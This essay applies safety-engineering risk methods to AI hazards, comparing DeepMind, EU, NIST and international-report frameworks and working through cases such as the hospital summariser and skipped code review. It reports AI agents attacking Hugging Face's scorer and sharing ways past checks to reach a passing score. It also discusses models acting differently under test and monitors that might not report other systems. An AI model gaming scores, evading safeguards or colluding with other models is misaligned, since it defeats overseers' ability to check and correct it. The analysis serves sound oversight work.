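Both kinds of error appeared in the Hugging Face attack. Agents impersonated one another by accident, raised false alarms and made confident but wrong forecasts, and METR never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer. Yet hundreds of them pursued the same aim for days. Sharing may even make erratic behaviour useful to the group, because a message board preserves the one attempt in 1,000 that worked, whereas averaging many attempts would cancel out the variation.

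### What this does to the count of layers

The distinction between erratic and consistent errors matters for AI checks as well as for agents. Suppose a check misses one dangerous action in ten. If its misses are erratic, a developer can run it three times on every action, and all three runs will miss only one in 1,000. If it always misses the same tenth, three runs still miss one in ten. If half its misses are of each kind, three runs cut the rate from 10% to about 5%, and more runs barely lower it further. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged several answers from one model. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is impractical for an agent's actions in the world, which it usually can't undo.

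Now suppose three checks each miss one dangerous action in ten, and that their blind spots are unrelated.

| Source of the agent's misbehaviour | What gets past all three checks | What a clean test record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic error | About one dangerous action in 1,000 | How rarely it errs on similar work |
| A fixed habit, such as one forbidden shortcut | For one habit in 1,000, every action; for the rest, none | Little about situations the tests left out |
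| A search for gaps | About one attempt in 1,000 until one succeeds, then nearly all until someone closes the gap | Nothing, if the system recognises the tests |

The first row is ordinary LOPA. Multiplying the failure rates works if they come from tasks as long as the real ones, since errors become more erratic as tasks get longer. In the second row, the average is the same but the risk is concentrated, because a habit that gets through does so in every copy of the model at once. But a habit doesn't change when a check blocks it, so a developer who finds it can correct it in all the copies.

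The Hugging Face agents belong in the third row, although their goal was a passing score. A system can look for gaps without any plan against its developers if a safeguard blocks its goal. If 1,200 such agents each make one attempt against the three checks, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets through, and the others can then copy its method. A fourth check of the same quality would reduce that chance to about 11%, but it wouldn't shorten the time a gap stays open after an agent finds it. OpenAI didn't discover three of the four June cases until August or September.

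## Choosing a risk method for each kind of AI hazard

How much three checks are worth depends on whether an agent's misbehaviour is erratic, habitual or a search for gaps. Usually nobody knows which at the start, so an analyst needs a way to sort hazards before choosing a calculation. Four questions do most of the work:

- Does anyone gain from the failure?
- Can the source of harm observe the safeguard?
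- Can it try again, using what it learned?
- Does it change when the safeguard changes?

A failure's past rate is a fair guide to its future rate if nobody gains from the failure, because nothing is searching for ways to cause it. If somebody does gain, the analyst also has to judge how much effort they would put in. Whoever gains need not be malicious, or even human. A team gets home earlier by skipping a check, and a model in training gets a higher score by taking a shortcut that its grader misses. Past frequencies can still be useful when somebody gains, since insurers price burglary from past claims.

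If a source of harm can observe a safeguard, it can target the safeguard's weakest point. Testers therefore need the detection rate on the inputs an opponent would choose, rather than the average rate. Keeping the safeguard's design secret helps only against this kind of hazard.

When a text summariser handles thousands of documents, a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely, so the expected number of errors is the error rate times the number of documents. If the source of harm learns from its failures, that calculation no longer works, and the useful measure is how much effort it needs to succeed. Limiting its attempts, for example by closing accounts, then also becomes a safeguard in its own right.

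The choice of risk method depends mostly on whether the hazard adapts to the safeguard, because that determines how long a measurement stays valid. A summariser's errors don't adapt, so if a new check catches half of them, an analyst can halve the estimate of harm. When an attacker adapts to the check, testers have to attack the new set of safeguards from scratch, because multiplying the layers' old failure rates is meaningless.

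If all four answers are no, the layers may still overlap, but an analyst can measure that overlap once and expect it to stay the same until the system itself changes.

### How current documents sort AI hazards

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) matches these questions most closely. It sorts hazards by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, companies and systems.

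They also handle each kind of hazard differently. The developer counters misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors. It counters misalignment by trying to train the right aims into the model, then guarding against the model as it would against an untrusted employee. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions. The areas overlap, so a misaligned system that recruits a criminal would call for the measures against both misalignment and misuse.

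But their definition of misalignment covers more than models that act as opponents. It includes any harm caused by the model or its training, such as a loan program rejecting too many applicants from minority groups. That program doesn't react to a fairness check, so an auditor can measure its error rate the way they would measure a faulty gauge's.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class both unreliable answers and loss of control as malfunctions, although an analyst would need very different evidence for each. They make no policy recommendations, so they don't prescribe a method for any group. They say that layering safeguards makes AI systems more robust. This is true for both malfunctions, but to very different degrees.

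The European Union's code sorts risks mainly by type of harm. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation. Companies must put all four through the same process, which includes estimating "the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be a word such as "unlikely", but a word has the same problem as a number if the probability depends on which safeguards an opponent meets.

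The code does treat opponents differently in places. Safeguards must hold up against people trying to break them. To guard against model theft, companies must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This is a design-basis threat, and unlike the American nuclear one, its numbers are public.

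NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, among other things. It lists countermeasures for each class of attack and warns that most of them are based on experience and have no proof of security. The report does not cover failures that no attacker causes.

The table shows where four hazards would fall in these schemes.

| Hazard | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Samwald and colleagues | NIST |
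|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summariser drops a digit from a drug dose | Malfunction | Mistake | None of the four main risks | Out of scope |
| A team switches off human review to meet a deadline | No clear place | No clear place | A weakness in safeguards | Out of scope |
| A person seeks help with a weapon | Malicious use | Misuse | Weapons | Misuse |
| A model behaves differently in tests | Malfunction | Misalignment | Loss of control | Out of scope unless an attacker caused it |

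The second row covers the bypass problem from the chemical plants. None of the four schemes has a separate category for it, which is a serious gap.

### One method for accidents and attacks

Some engineers would rather use one method for every kind of hazard. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, proposed a model that treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. *From Silos to Systems* traces how she and John Thomas used it to build System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes three steps. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and diagrams who controls what, then looks for control actions that could put the system in a dangerous state, and finally works out how each of those actions could happen.

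A manager who can stop an AI agent might fail to stop it, stop it too late, or stop it halfway through a job that is dangerous to leave unfinished. A late stop could result from a broken alarm, a slow handover or an agent that hides what it is doing. All three lead to the same unsafe action, so one STPA analysis can cover accidental and deliberate causes together. STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, explicitly adds deliberate causes. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites studies that extend STPA to safety and security together, including one on autonomous ships.

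Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose agents can change its own software. They set aside fault trees and bow-ties because these are designed to find a failed part or a clear triggering event, and people may lose control gradually without either. They also rejected probabilities for loss of control because there is no agreed way to break it into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature.

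Carlucci and colleagues found that an agent acting every ten seconds would take 180 actions during the 30-minute delay in their imaginary company's monitoring. They also found that developers' published rules name someone who can widen an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it. They worked from public documents, so real companies may have filled these gaps privately.

The method doesn't estimate how likely any route to harm is or how strong a safeguard has to be. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would find different hazards in the same sources, so a regulator couldn't easily use the result as a pass mark. The method also depends on what the analysts can imagine, a weakness that StJohn-Green saw in attack trees. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly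 confident that a safety case has missed nothing important. The method is most useful before the four questions, because it produces a list of causes, and the questions then show which causes can have a measured rate and which need testing by attack.

### Four cases

| Hazard | Does anyone gain? | Can it observe the safeguard? | Can it learn and retry? | Does it respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped digit | No | No | No | No |
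| Skipped review | Yes, the team saves time | Yes | Yes | Yes, when review gets slower |
| Weapons help | Yes | Partly, through refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Different behaviour in tests | Perhaps, through a better score | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unknown |

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, and six summaries in a random sample of 30,000 give the wrong dose. The ordinary methods of process safety apply. The error rate is about two in 10,000, with a plausible range from one in 14,000 to one in 2,300. At a million summaries a year, that would be about 200 wrong doses before any check. Bengio and colleagues say that current techniques can't cut failure rates to the level many high-stakes uses require, so the hospital also needs a check outside the model, such as a simple program that could compare every dose in the summary with the original record.

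A regulator could ask for the sample, broken down by type of note, and for a new one after each model update. It should also ask how many of the program's missed errors the pharmacist misses too, because both may struggle with the same handwriting. The hospital may quote two wrong doses per 10,000 summaries, with the range, for the notes and model it tested, but not the model's score on a general benchmark. It also may not multiply the miss rates of the program and the pharmacist as if they were independent.

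A low error rate still wouldn't show that the summaries are safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the general point that reliability and safety are related but different. For instance, a summariser that faithfully copies a dose the doctor has since changed is reliable but dangerous.

Suppose a software company has people review changes written by AI agents, and reviewers miss 20% of the dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 changes, 200 went out unreviewed, so the company reports 98% coverage. But 100 of the changes affected security settings, and the team skipped review for 40 of those in the week before a deadline. Review fails to catch 52% of the dangerous changes to security settings (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2).

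Here the regulator needs logs that match skipped reviews to deadlines and to the risk of each change. It should also ask who can stop a release, because Carlucci and colleagues found that public records don't name that person. The company may quote the 40% of reviews skipped, with the dates and type of change. It may not quote the reviewers' 20% miss rate as the probability that review fails, or the 98% as evidence that review works. As at Institute, managers can ask the team why it skipped the reviews. The best remedy may be more reviewers or fewer changes at once.

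When the hazard is that a model could help someone with weapons, the developer should state which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop, then have skilled testers attack them, adapting their methods as they go. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in far more effort. If the developer argues instead that the model is too weak to help, it has to show that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. Shah and colleagues cite work in which techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

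A regulator could ask who the testers were, how long they attacked, what access they had, and how quickly the company fixed what they found. The EU code requires testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, but the developer writes the scenarios that define those people. A regulator could require the developer to describe them as specifically as the code describes its ten professionals with €1 million.

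The developer can report that five experts who knew how the filters worked each spent 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But it should not present the share of harmful requests it blocks as the chance that an attacker will fail. If the filters block 99,900 clumsy requests and miss all 100 from one skilled attacker, the developer has blocked 99.9% of requests even though the skilled attacker succeeded every time.

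When a model behaves differently in tests than in use, an analyst can't answer the four questions, because the behaviour might come from confusion, a habit learned in training or an attempt to hide something. If the possible harm is severe, the developer should therefore build a safety argument that doesn't depend on the model's aims. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, testers prompt or train the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the harmful act, and measure whether the safeguards around the model stop the attempt.

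Suppose those safeguards stop all 200 separate attempts. The developer can then say that a model with this skill and setup probably succeeds less than 1.5% of the time. The developer cannot use the model's clean record in ordinary tests to estimate how often it misbehaves in use. The regulator should ask whether the AI monitors could be misaligned too, since Shah and colleagues warn that a monitor might choose not to report the other system. It could also ask the developer to compare tests with logs of real work. If a model took forbidden shortcuts in 30 of 10,000 real tasks and in none of 10,000 matching tests, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

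### What the wrong choice costs

Treating a deliberate attacker as a source of random faults understates the risk. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 10,000, and a company receives 500 requests for weapons help a year. If those requests arrived like random faults, one would get through every 20 years on average. But if one person sends 10,000 variations, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, even if that person learns nothing between attempts.

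The opposite mistake wastes money on the wrong protection. Suppose the hospital fears that somebody will tamper with its notes, and expects this to happen once in ten years and cause 50 wrong doses. Tampering adds about five wrong doses a year to the 200 that the summariser causes by itself. If the hospital spends its whole budget on keeping intruders out, at least 200 a year remain. If it instead buys a program that catches nine in ten of the summariser's errors, about 25 remain, including those from tampering.

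Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a hospital hides its errors for fear of helping an attacker, other hospitals won't know to look for the same fault. A company that treats its staff as saboteurs gives them a reason to hide skipped reviews, which the company needs to know about.

The best argument for treating a hazard as an adversary when in doubt is Shah and colleagues' claim that defences built for adversaries should also stop mistakes. This is true when preventing an attack and preventing a mistake mean restricting the same action. An agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them deliberately or by accident. But a filter for weapons requests won't catch a wrong drug dose. Shah and colleagues' argument concerns harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and a regulator shouldn't extend it to everyday errors.

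A measure that suits one hazard can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that does what its user wants is less likely to turn against that user, but it is also more useful to a user with bad intentions. They think some alignment methods could avoid this tradeoff in principle. For now, a developer who trains a model to be more obedient should test it again for misuse.

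### When the answer is unclear or changes

If an analyst can't tell whether a hazard is strategic, the size of the possible loss should decide how to treat it. Suppose testing by attack costs £1 million and would prevent the whole loss if the hazard is strategic. For a possible loss of £500 million, the testing is worth paying for if the chance that the hazard is strategic is above 0.2%, but for a loss of £2 million, that chance has to be above 50%. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely, but it is often clear whether it is above the threshold.

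The developer can also test for adaptation by changing a safeguard and tracking the number of failures. Suppose 80 of an AI system's 100 monthly failures follow one pattern, and the developer blocks it. If nothing adapts, about 20 failures a month should remain. If the total climbs back towards 100 through new patterns, something is adapting, and the developer has to find out whether it is the users, the staff or the model. A total that stays at 20 is weaker evidence that nothing is adapting, because an opponent may be waiting.

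The answers also go out of date. If the hospital starts training its summariser on doctors' ratings, the model is rewarded for summaries that look right, whether or not they are. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, relying on evidence published before December 2025, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that July didn't escape permanently, but they could observe their safeguards and learn from one another's attempts.

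A review on a fixed date can miss such changes. The EU code asks companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. A developer could likewise write down what would change the answer to each of the four questions from "no" to "yes", and reassess when it happens. For a summariser, such a change might be a new training method or permission to edit the patient's record.

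For abilities that testers can measure, Shah and colleagues describe setting a warning that a model triggers some months before it becomes dangerous. The warning has to leave enough time to build the safeguards the more capable model needs. If new monitoring takes six months to build and the warning comes four months ahead, the company has to hold the model back for two months or run it with safeguards designed for a weaker one.
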